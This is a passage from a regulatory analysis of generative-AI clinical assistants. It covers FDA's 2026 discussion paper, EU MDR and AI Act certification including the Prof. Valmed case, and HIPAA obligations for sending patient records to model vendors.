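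FDA also runs a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can collect real-world data without first obtaining premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA's clearest account of how it might assess such devices is its non-binding discussion paper of 18 August. The discussion paper is 30 pages long and includes 26 questions, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

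The paper places each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, in four steps: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other measures the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison-ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only supplies information. An autonomous prescription of antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below an autonomous order for clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

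The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a function count as less directive. It would also consider how a long conversation might develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. It would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm, as well as missing an emergency.

Covington notes that the grid does not help a company decide whether its function is a device and has no stated link to classes I, II and III. Covington adds that FDA suggests more testing for higher-risk functions but does not say how much for each part of the grid.

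#### Ten things to test

FDA models its approach to testing on the way doctors qualify. Examiners cannot test a trainee on every possible case, so they assess knowledge and judgement and then supervise the trainee's practice. The equivalent for a device starts with benchmarking, which is large-scale testing, outside patient care, of the finished product as the company will deploy it. The paper proposes ten elements, and the manufacturer would use those that fit the device's purpose and risk.

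| Group | Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Speed of escalation, false reassurance, unnecessary alarms |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, drift over long chats, excessive refusals |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
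| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity for the reader, coercive wording, over-reliance |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of inputs |
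| Generalisability | Subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agentic | Multi-step action | Safe planning, tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

Manufacturers would set the test methods and passing scores before testing, and graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer. FDA would apply the same rule to a language model used as a grader. Public benchmarks are a weak basis for this testing because a foundation model may have been trained on the questions, and because strong models may already score near the maximum.

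A more basic problem, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is that FDA does not explain how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Pass marks should follow from those requirements, so without that guidance a manufacturer could run all ten kinds of test and still have no principled way to decide what counts as passing.

#### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show what happens with real patients and hurried staff, so FDA adds five ways of checking performance in conditions closer to practice. These are listed in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

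- Retrospective evaluation runs the device on inputs from past patients, with synthetic cases where real data are scarce.
- Shadow deployment runs it alongside live care and records its answers without showing them to staff.
- Standardised patient interactions use trained actors.
- In clinician adjudication, doctors judge the device's output on real cases, with or without knowing its source.
- A prospective study follows actual use and may be a randomised trial.

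FDA says that a prospective study might not always be necessary. Where there is no single right answer, the benchmark could be the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The second standard could be much easier to meet, so the choice would affect which products pass. FDA also asks how large such studies should be. Lenz considers this the main practical difficulty, since the methods have precedents in other kinds of device.

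#### Less certainty before sale

The most consequential proposal is that FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after sale. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and checking for performance drift.

Innolitics argues for relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after launch. A premarket study examines one version of a model in one population, months before launch, and a small firm must pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest, because it proposed a version of this idea to FDA in 2024 and sells the kind of engineering it would require. But its point about the limits of a single premarket study is sound for products whose models change every year or so.

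The drawback is that patients are the first to encounter failures. The trade-off looks more defensible when a doctor reviews each output than when an instruction goes straight to someone at home, because the doctor may catch an error before it does harm. It also depends on firms monitoring their products properly. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose. In her experience, vendors do not always keep their products performing well.

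### Legal authority and the comments

FDA left open whether it has the authority to carry out these proposals. Lenz reads the premarket proposals as fitting existing processes, but the postmarket ones as possibly needing new authority. For example, the quality regulation requires fresh verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but performance can drift without any design change. Lenz adds that FDA has previously said postmarket data could fill gaps in premarket evidence, but has been reluctant to accept such data in practice.

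FDA can already write postmarket surveillance into the special controls for a class II device type, and it can order surveillance of certain devices whose failure would be likely to cause serious harm. But the statute requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before FDA grants a De Novo request or a premarket approval. Monitoring might reduce the evidence needed to meet that standard, but it could not replace the standard unless Congress changed the law.

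RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to plan testing but opposes turning them into a new classification system. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, since otherwise two manufacturers could place similar products in different cells. It also warns that sharp lines between cells would encourage firms to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" too, arguing that tests should cover defined tasks and not imply general, human-like ability. That objection has some merit, since a reviewer can learn little about a model's dose arithmetic from a good score on knowledge questions, though FDA's ten elements already separate the two.

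The Chamber asks FDA not to presume that software is higher risk merely because its user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that prepares questions for the next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. Function C is the second kind, so it would be high-risk even under this business lobby's version of the grid.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that doctors' and hospitals' groups want FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants closer oversight of chatbots however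 their makers market them, which goes well beyond the paper.

Commenters in an earlier round disagreed over whether FDA needs new tools to regulate generative AI. The device industry's lobby group AdvaMed held that existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology said the authorisation routes needed updating (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). FDA has not yet settled the question.

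### Routes for Functions B and C

Function C directs a patient to change an insulin dose, and an FDA example puts that kind of advice in the high-risk part of the grid. The company has no suitable predicate for its current design because the language model works out the dose. It would do better to copy UpDoc's division of work, in which a clinician enters the plan, ordinary code calculates the dose, and the model only talks to the patient. The company could then file a traditional 510(k) with UpDoc as the predicate. It would have to limit the function to adults with type 2 diabetes, because FDA cleared UpDoc on the condition that people with type 1 do not use it.

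It should also plan for more evidence than UpDoc's public record contains. Going by FDA's ten benchmark elements, the obvious tests are whether the model records spoken numbers correctly across accents and repeated runs, and whether it recognises a patient describing dangerously low blood sugar. The app should display the dose directly from the code so that the model cannot misstate it.

Function B proposes a treatment and leaves the decision to the doctor, so it counts as information that directs an action. Its position on the other axis depends on the patient's condition. In a hospital the same function may advise on a skin rash and on sepsis, and the company would have to plan for the more serious case. The company is unlikely to find a cleared device that suggests treatments across so many conditions, so a De Novo request is the likely route. It would begin with a pre-submission, a formal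 request for FDA's written feedback on the planned evidence. A sensible minimum of evidence would be a shadow deployment followed by clinicians' review of the recorded suggestions, and urgent conditions might also need a prospective study. If FDA decided that special controls could not manage the risk, Function B would stay in class III and need premarket approval.

The company can shorten the process by limiting its request to one condition, which makes the consequences and the right answers easier to define. Meanwhile, it could sell the narrower version that lists options for non-urgent conditions, if FDA agrees it is not a device.

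## Getting a device function certified in the European Union

Functions B and C are devices in Munich too. Europe has no counterpart of FDA that approves medical devices, according to VDE, a German technology association that advises device makers. The manufacturer applies the CE mark itself once it has shown that the product is safe and fulfils its medical purpose. For most products above the lowest risk class, the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices.

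### Classes and Rule 11

The MDR has four device classes, I (low risk), IIa, IIb and III (high risk), and Rule 11 determines the class of software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions starts in class IIa. *KI in der Medizin*, a German guide for businesses from Digitalzentrum Chemnitz, explains that such software moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Rule 11 also covers software that monitors the body, and leaves all other software in class I.

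Read literally, the rule would put much treatment advice in class III, because many wrong treatments can be fatal. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on software, the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision, which softens this effect.

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
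|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Unlike FDA's proposed grid, this table leads directly to a class, but it is guidance, and a notified body may classify a product differently. If the manufacturer and the notified body cannot agree, the national authority decides.

The class determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. A class III device normally requires a clinical investigation, a study of the device in patients, and the notified body examines the technical file of every such device. For classes IIa and IIb, it can examine a sample of the manufacturer's devices, but this does little to reduce the review for a company with only one or two products.

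### What the notified body assesses

By December 2025, member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The proposal acknowledges that certification times are hard to predict and that practice differs across the EU. The manufacturer picks one body whose designation covers its kind of product. At DQS, one of these bodies, the process starts with pre-application contact and a quotation, according to its *Service Description & Conformity Assessment Procedures according to MDR*. DQS then reviews the application, signs a written contract with the manufacturer and assesses the manufacturer's quality management system.

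That system overlaps heavily with the one FDA requires. The body also examines the technical documentation, which describes the device and its intended purpose, shows how the manufacturer controls each risk, and reports the test results. The description of the company's assistant has to cover the same components as the American submission. The manufacturer cannot document how the vendor built the model, so the usual approach is to treat the model as software of unknown provenance, a term from the international standard for medical software. The manufacturer then specifies what it needs the model to do, looks for known faults, and designs the rest of the product to catch failures.

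The file also includes a separate clinical evaluation, which European guidance divides into three parts for software. The manufacturer has to show that the output has an accepted link to the patient's condition, that the software produces the output accurately and reliably, and that using the software gives clinically relevant results in the intended patients. For an insulin app, these parts would concern the dosing rules, the software's handling of the inputs, and users' blood sugar. The manufacturer can draw on published literature, its own studies, or data on an equivalent device.

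Equivalence to another device is harder to use than a predicate device in the American system. A manufacturer that claims equivalence under the MDR must have sufficient access to the other device's data, which competitors seldom share. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on AI in medicine, reports that regulators have given little guidance on suitable methods for the clinical evaluation of AI.

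If the assessment succeeds, the notified body issues a certificate for up to five years. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark and the body's identification number on the product. The body then audits the manufacturer at least once a year, and the manufacturer must get its approval before making certain changes.

### Prof. Valmed, a certified language-model product

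One language-model product, Prof. Valmed, has been through this process and been tested independently. It is a German tool for healthcare professionals that answers ordinary-language questions with references. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025) announced in April that a notified body had certified the tool in class IIb, and called it the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support to reach that class. VDE is not a neutral source, since it advised the company and co-founded the firm that developed the software.

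*World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, a summary by the consultancy Hardian Health of a webinar with Prof. Valmed's founders, gives the most detailed public account of the device's certification. The process took 18 months, and the notified body, MDC, had no earlier case to follow. Prof. Valmed uses GPT-4 to search and summarise a closed library of 2.5 million medical documents, and its makers declared the model as software of unknown provenance. One founder said the model contributes the "conversational and the combinatorial power" and does not affect the quality of the documents.

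The company ran its clinical evaluation in three phases. It asked the system hundreds of questions several times to check consistency, compared it with board-certified specialists, and then had professionals from different backgrounds try it. It tested about 900 questions in total and reported a "safety index" of 0.26, which it interpreted as a very low risk of harm to someone who followed the advice directly. Hardian Health gives no scale for the index, so the figure is hard to interpret by itself.

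Prof. Valmed's certified scope is narrower than "medical copilot" suggests. *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, a blog post by its competitor iatroX, summarises the instructions for use. Users must have medical training, the tool recommends options for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, and nobody should base a decision on it alone. According to iatroX, Prof. Valmed's terms of use also state that the tool makes no patient-specific recommendations. This seems hard to reconcile with the European rule that device software must benefit individual patients. Presumably the tool meets that rule because doctors ask it about individual patients.

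Outsiders cannot check the company's evidence because neither the methods nor the results of the certification tests are public. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues ran their own test in June 2025, reported in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (2026). They asked the chatbot 130 neurology questions based on American guidelines, four times each.

| Rating of Prof. Valmed's answers | Share |
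|---|---|
| Correct | 76.2% |
| Inaccurate | 14.6% |
| Wrong | 6.9% |
| Refused | 2.3% |

Ratings varied between repetitions for 17 of the 130 questions. The tool did significantly better than eight of the 16 other models or configurations tested earlier with the same questions, and significantly worse than one, a reasoning model restricted to two neurology websites. All the refusals concerned the diagnosis of brain death and may reflect a deliberate safeguard.

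Rheumatologists found much the same. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) compared the three systems on 60 case descriptions. Prof. Valmed's first suggestion matched the true diagnosis in 23.3% of cases, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 35.0% for OpenEvidence, a free medical search tool. None of the differences between any two systems was statistically significant. Prof. Valmed often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the case, many of them drug information sheets.

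Both studies used published cases that the models may have seen in training, and diagnosing rare rheumatic diseases from a short description is harder than looking up a guideline. Still, the results don't suggest that a certified product answers better than an uncertified one. The certificate shows that somebody has defined the users, controlled the risks and taken responsibility for faults. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that certification slows the adoption of newer models. Prof. Valmed relies on GPT-4, which fits that suspicion.

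A company can also certify a small part of a product. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* announces certification of a function that suggests diagnosis and procedure codes next to the note its AI scribe has written. Choosing billing codes might look like clerical work, so the decision to certify this function suggests that some makers read the European definition of a medical device cautiously.

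### Devices a hospital makes for itself

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make a device for its own patients without a notified body or a CE mark. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. The institution must work under an appropriate quality management system, keep documentation, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

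A hospital that builds its own device must also justify why an equivalent device on the market cannot meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. Every new certified product makes this harder to justify. A German hospital that built its own version of Prof. Valmed would have to explain why it did not buy the original. A tool that reads the hospital's own records, as Scout does at Duke, would be easier to justify.

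The Munich hospital cannot use the exemption for the assistant in the example, because a company makes and sells it. If the hospital built its own assistant on a vendor's model, it could use the exemption, but it would lose it by sharing the assistant with a sister hospital that is a separate legal entity.

### When the AI Act applies as well

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party assessment under that law. The MDR is one of these laws, so AI software in class IIa or above is high-risk. Class I software and devices made under Article 5(5) of the MDR generally are not, because no notified body is involved.

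Splitting a product into parts may not avoid this. Suppose the company copies UpDoc and uses the model only for the conversation. A 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for user assistance or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. The model could still count as a safety component, because recording the wrong blood-sugar reading would endanger the patient's health.

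The AI Act also lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including the triage of emergency patients, so a triage tool can be high-risk even if it is not a device.

#### What Articles 9 to 15 add

Much of what the Act requires resembles device law. The differences matter most for data, logs and human oversight.

| Article | Requirement | What is new for a device maker |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Risks to fundamental rights as well as to health |
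| 10 | Data governance | Representative data and checks for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Detail on the AI's design, data and testing |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Automatic logs throughout the system's life |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Accuracy levels and known limits in the instructions |
| 14 | Human oversight | People able to understand, override and stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Defences against attacks aimed at AI, such as manipulated inputs |

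For systems developed without training a model, the data rules in Article 10 of the AI Act apply only to the test data. The Act does not make clear how far a company that builds on a vendor's pre-trained model is responsible for the vendor's data.

Article 14's human oversight requirement is hardest to meet for Function C. A doctor can override a suggestion from Function B, but Function C's output goes to a patient using a syringe at home. The company would probably have to assign oversight to the clinician who set the treatment plan, and build alerts and limits that let the clinician step in.

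#### What the model vendor must provide

Two provisions address the company's dependence on its vendor. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It covers matters such as the model's architecture, how to integrate it, its usage policies, and the type and origin of the training data. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and some open-source models are exempt.

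For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) also requires the maker and any supplier of a model, tool or service to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows authorities to fine firms that breach this article. It also confirms that the exemption for free, open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models.

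Such a duty would give a small company more leverage with a large vendor. But Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, and the same amendment postponed their start. Until those rules apply, the company has only the Article 53 documents and whatever it can negotiate.

#### One file for two laws

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need two certificates. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board published MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance on how the AI Act and device law fit together. It explains that a manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation and build the AI Act's quality requirements into its existing system. In practice the company would add a bias analysis to its validation report and a logging specification to its software file, then sign a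 single declaration covering both laws. MDCG 2025-6 predates the 2026 amendment, so the dates it gives are outdated.

The notified body needs to be competent in both the MDR and the AI Act. Under the amendment, bodies already designated under the MDR may assess the AI requirements if their designation covered certain points of competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment also adds codes that define what each body may assess, including one for generative AI, so the company should check that its notified body intends to apply for that code.

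#### The delay to August 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply to devices from 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 August 2028. The rules for Annex III uses, including emergency triage, apply from 2 December 2027. Under the amendment, a device that is also an Annex III system must follow the device procedure, but the amendment does not specify which of the two dates applies to it.

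The European Parliament passed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, but sources differ on when it was adopted. Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

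The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. Without the others, a manufacturer has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means and then persuade a notified body that has just as little guidance.

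The amendment also gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to identify AI Act duties it can limit because product law already offers equivalent protection. The Commission's guidelines on combining the two sets of rules are due by 1 August 2027. That would leave manufacturers a year to adapt.

### The proposal to revise the MDR

The European Commission based its December 2025 proposal on an evaluation that found the MDR was making devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost. Small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry.

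Two of the proposed changes would affect language models. A new Rule 11 would tie a product's class more closely to the seriousness of the patient's situation. Some software now in class IIa could drop to class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. The second change would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Under the amended Act, only Article 6(1), one article on real-world testing and the closing provisions apply directly to products in Section B. Articles 9 to 15 would apply to devices only through requirements written into device law.

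MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, supports the move to Section B. Supporters argue that the MDR already requires risk management, clinical evidence and independent assessment, so a second set of rules adds cost and delay with little gain in safety. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), notes support among several national delegations for a single framework covering devices that use AI.

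Testing and certification bodies oppose the move. They fear losing AI-specific safeguards that device law does not spell out, such as rules on bias in data, logging and human oversight. Both sides have a financial interest, since these bodies stand to lose business and manufacturers stand to save money, so the arguments have to be judged on their content.

The 2026 amendment partly supports both sides. Its preamble states that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, which favours the certifiers. But the amendment also lets the Commission lift overlapping duties, a power it would not need if no duties overlapped.

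Machinery, which the same amendment moved to Section B, is a more useful comparison. The law obliges the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 to avoid a gap. The device proposal gives the Commission powers to set AI requirements, and the Council of the European Union reports that some delegations want to add to them. If the final text contains a similar obligation and deadline, much of the objection will no longer apply. Otherwise, general rules that do not mention training data could apply to devices for years.

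Device makers would also lose some protection under the move, because Article 25(4), which obliges model vendors to help them, would no longer apply directly to medical devices. That article is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over for machinery. For a company that depends on a vendor's model, this loss might outweigh the savings on paperwork.

The Council of the European Union reported in June that Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, and the governments had not yet agreed on a common position. The company should therefore plan on the current Rule 11 and on Section A.

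### Functions B and C in Munich

Function B drives clinical management, in the guidance's terms, because the doctor makes the final decision. The hospital will use it for sepsis as well as rashes, so the situation can be critical, which points to class IIb. A notified body could argue that a single, specific suggestion amounts to treating the patient, which would mean class III. The company can reduce this risk by excluding emergencies from the intended purpose and by listing options, which would also help it in San Diego. In the table, a version for serious but not critical conditions falls into class IIa. The company would still have to account for doctors who use it in emergencies, since the MDR requires manufacturers to manage foreseeable misuse.

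Function C tells the patient what to do, so it belongs in the column for software that treats. The company should expect at least class IIb. A severe overdose of insulin can kill, so a notified body might choose class III, and a clinical investigation would normally follow. Limiting the function to adults with type 2 diabetes and to doses within a range that a clinician has set strengthens the case for IIb. Prof. Valmed would not serve as an equivalent device, because it answers professionals' questions and does not calculate doses.

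Both functions need a notified body, so both will be high-risk under the AI Act. If the manufacturer lawfully puts the first unit of a design on the market before 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties apply to that design only once it changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The company might just qualify. If certification took 18 months, as it did for Prof. Valmed, an application made now would lead to a certificate in about June 2028. But in the example the vendor withdraws the model version a year after the sale. By then the high-risk duties would be in force, and if the replacement counted as a significant change of design, the company would need a file that satisfies both laws. Collecting the bias analysis, the logs and the vendor's documentation during the first application is easier than reconstructing them in 2029.

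## Handling patient data in use under HIPAA

HIPAA applies to all three of the assistant's functions, whether or not they are medical devices, because each one sends part of a patient's record through the company's software to the model vendor. HIPAA's Privacy Rule controls who may use the record and for what purpose, and its Security Rule sets out how they must protect it.

### The hospital, the company and the vendor

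The hospital is a covered entity. According to HHS, the federal health department that enforces HIPAA, the term includes health plans, health care providers and the clearinghouses that process billing data between them. Providers qualify if they send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically, as practically every hospital does. Some covered entities are less obvious, such as the employee benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts. In June 2026 HHS announced a settlement with those plans over a ransomware attack.

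HIPAA covers protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information held by a covered entity or its contractor. Deleting the patient's name from a prompt is not enough to exempt it from HIPAA, because dates and record numbers can also identify people.

The company is a business associate, meaning a contractor that handles PHI on a covered entity's behalf. The model vendor is one too, even though it has no contract with the hospital, because HIPAA extends the term to subcontractors. HHS can penalise either of them directly. A vendor that deletes every prompt within seconds is still a business associate. HHS limits the exception for carriers, such as the postal service, to firms that only transport information, and a model vendor has to process the readable text to answer. HHS treats even a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key as a business associate.

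### What the hospital may put in a prompt

The Privacy Rule typically requires a patient's authorisation before a hospital discloses PHI, except for treatment, payment and health care operations. Treatment includes providing, coordinating or managing care (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *HIPAA Privacy Rule in Focus*, 2025). All three functions fit that description, so the hospital does not need each patient's signature. A letter asking an insurer to approve a drug counts as payment, and checking a sample of the assistant's summaries for errors counts as operations. The company could not safely rely on any of these exceptions to use the same summaries to improve a product it sells to other hospitals.

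The Privacy Rule gives most kinds of PHI the same protection, including genetic data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). The exception is psychotherapy notes, which therapists keep apart from the rest of the record. These notes need specific authorisation before disclosure, so the company should make sure its retrieval step cannot reach them. HIPAA leaves stricter laws in place. Separate federal rules protect records from substance-use treatment programmes, and California has its own medical confidentiality statute.

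Under the Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard, an organisation must also make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request no more PHI than a permitted purpose needs. It must specifically justify using a whole medical record. The standard does not apply when a provider requests PHI for treatment or when someone discloses it to a provider for treatment, so a doctor treating a patient can ask another hospital for the full file.

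The treatment exception to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard does not cover everything connected with treatment. A model vendor is not a health care provider, so a disclosure to it does not clearly qualify, and the exception does not cover a hospital's internal uses. The company could reasonably reply that the doctor made the request and the software only carried it out, but the hospital gains little by relying on this argument, because the developers can limit what the retrieval step returns. Scout's default two-year search window, for example, reduces the number of records in each prompt. Function A needs the notes from one hospital stay and a few standing facts such as allergies. But a summary that omits a drug allergy could hurt the patient, and the standard does not require an organisation to leave out information the task needs.

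HHS finalised changes to the Privacy Rule in November 2026. The proposed version included a further exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination, as Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes. A hospital should check the final wording before relying on that exception.

### The business associate agreement

The hospital needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the company before it sends any PHI, and the company needs one with the vendor. The BAA must state which uses of PHI it permits and require the contractor to safeguard the data and report unauthorised uses. When the contract ends, the contractor must return or destroy the data if feasible. The company cannot give the vendor wider rights than the hospital gave the company.

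The closest enforcement case predates today's language models. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay $2.7 million after HHS found a range of failures, including storing more than 3,000 people's records on a cloud server without a BAA. Trainee doctors had been keeping patient information in Google's online services. A trainee who pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account creates much the same problem for the hospital.

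A BAA can meet all the legal requirements and still leave important questions about a language model unanswered.

#### Retention and human review

Model vendors often keep prompts for a time to investigate misuse, and their staff may read some of them. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which is part of the company's BAA, currently requires customers that send PHI through the API to use one of four "modified retention" settings.

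| Setting | What OpenAI keeps | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention | Nothing, on eligible endpoints | No |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No abuse logs, but possibly data that a feature needs in order to work | No |
| Safety Retention | Content that automated classifiers flag as a possible violation, or that the law requires it to keep | Possible for that content |
| Eyes Off | Abuse logs, and possibly data that a feature needs | Only if the law requires it |

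OpenAI may choose the retention setting unless the customer has signed separate terms. A company that tells a hospital that OpenAI keeps nothing could therefore be wrong without knowing it. The company should get Zero Data Retention in writing and check that each API service (endpoint) it calls is eligible.

HIPAA does not forbid human review at the vendor. A BAA may let a business associate use PHI for its own proper management and administration, and a vendor can argue that this includes investigating abuse. The hospital may still prefer to prohibit human review, because the reviewers have no part in the patient's care.

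Automated screening can continue even when no one reads the prompts. OpenAI may run classifiers over the content and keep the results, such as dates, counts and confidence scores, without the content itself. If the results indicate persistent or material violations, OpenAI can suspend the service or end the BAA on notice. Clinical text often mentions overdoses, self-harm and assault, and a mistaken suspension would stop a hospital's software, so the company should ask the vendor how its classifiers handle medical prompts.

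#### Subcontractors and the vendor's own use

The vendor must also obtain an agreement from every firm that handles the prompt on its behalf. This obligation does not cover services the customer connects itself. For example, OpenAI's BAA does not cover third-party services that its coding agent, Codex, reaches on a customer's instructions. If the hospital links an assistant to its email or calendar, it also needs a BAA with the provider of that service.

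A business associate may use PHI only as its agreement allows. OpenAI lists "no training on data" among the features of ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organisations. A company buying API access should look for the same commitment in its own contract, and for a clause on whether the vendor may de-identify the data and then use it.

Vendors also impose duties on their customers. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* barred customers from telling anyone that a human had produced the model's output. Under the 2026 guide, customers may not put PHI in support requests, so an engineer who attaches a failing prompt containing PHI to a ticket breaches the terms.

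### What the vendors' agreements cover

A BAA with a vendor does not cover all of its products. OpenAI's guide excludes the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, as well as ChatGPT Business, whose name could mislead a small clinic. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists what was eligible in November 2026, including ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians and the API with modified retention.

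OpenAI says customers can now accept its standard business associate agreement (BAA) for the API online, without an enterprise contract, if they have an established history of using the API. A new company may have to build that history using invented patient data.

Coverage varies by feature, even within one eligible product. In ChatGPT, the BAA covers voice, web search and agents that work on a user's computer. OpenAI sends no web queries from these workspaces to outside search engines such as Bing. The BAA does not cover "improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats, scheduled tasks that start when something happens in a connected app, or browser use and network access for work that agents do in OpenAI's cloud. These excluded features are off by default, but an administrator can turn them on for work that involves no PHI. The hospital then depends on its staff to keep PHI out of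 them.

The lists of covered features change quickly. The July guide excluded the cloud version of Codex, but the November page included it. According to that page, recent additions may not yet be listed, and unlisted features are not automatically covered. A hospital should therefore keep a dated copy of the list it relied on.

According to Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers*, coverage for Claude Enterprise also depends partly on an organisation-wide setting called the HIPAA configuration. Applying it extends coverage to Claude Code, a coding agent, and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, when they run on a staff member's own computer. A hospital that signed the BAA but never applied the setting could wrongly assume that its staff may use these agents with patient records.

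Some vendors let customers choose where their data is stored. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and other locations. HIPAA does not require PHI to stay in the United States, but the hospital should consider the storage location in its risk analysis.

### Risk analysis for prompts, logs, stores and agents

The Security Rule requires covered entities and business associates to assess the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic PHI. In practice, an organisation finds every place where PHI is stored or travels and works out what could go wrong there. It estimates how likely and how severe each problem is, then reduces the risks to a reasonable level. The rule is not specific to any technology, so the hospital and the company must each work out how it applies to the assistant.

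The company should also check where prompts go besides the model vendor. Developers often log whole prompts and answers to reproduce errors, and those logs can hold thousands of patients' notes in a system with weaker access controls than the health record. If the company sends its logs to an outside monitoring service, that service becomes a business associate too. The simplest remedy is to log less and delete logs sooner, though the company will need some records to investigate a harmful answer.

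The retrieval step may use a separate store containing copies of the notes and their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. Researchers have reconstructed text from embeddings, so the hospital should protect them like the notes. A search must also return only passages that the person asking is allowed to see. Otherwise a receptionist could use the assistant to read notes they aren't allowed to open in the health record. When a doctor corrects the record, the hospital must also update the store, or the model will keep repeating the error.

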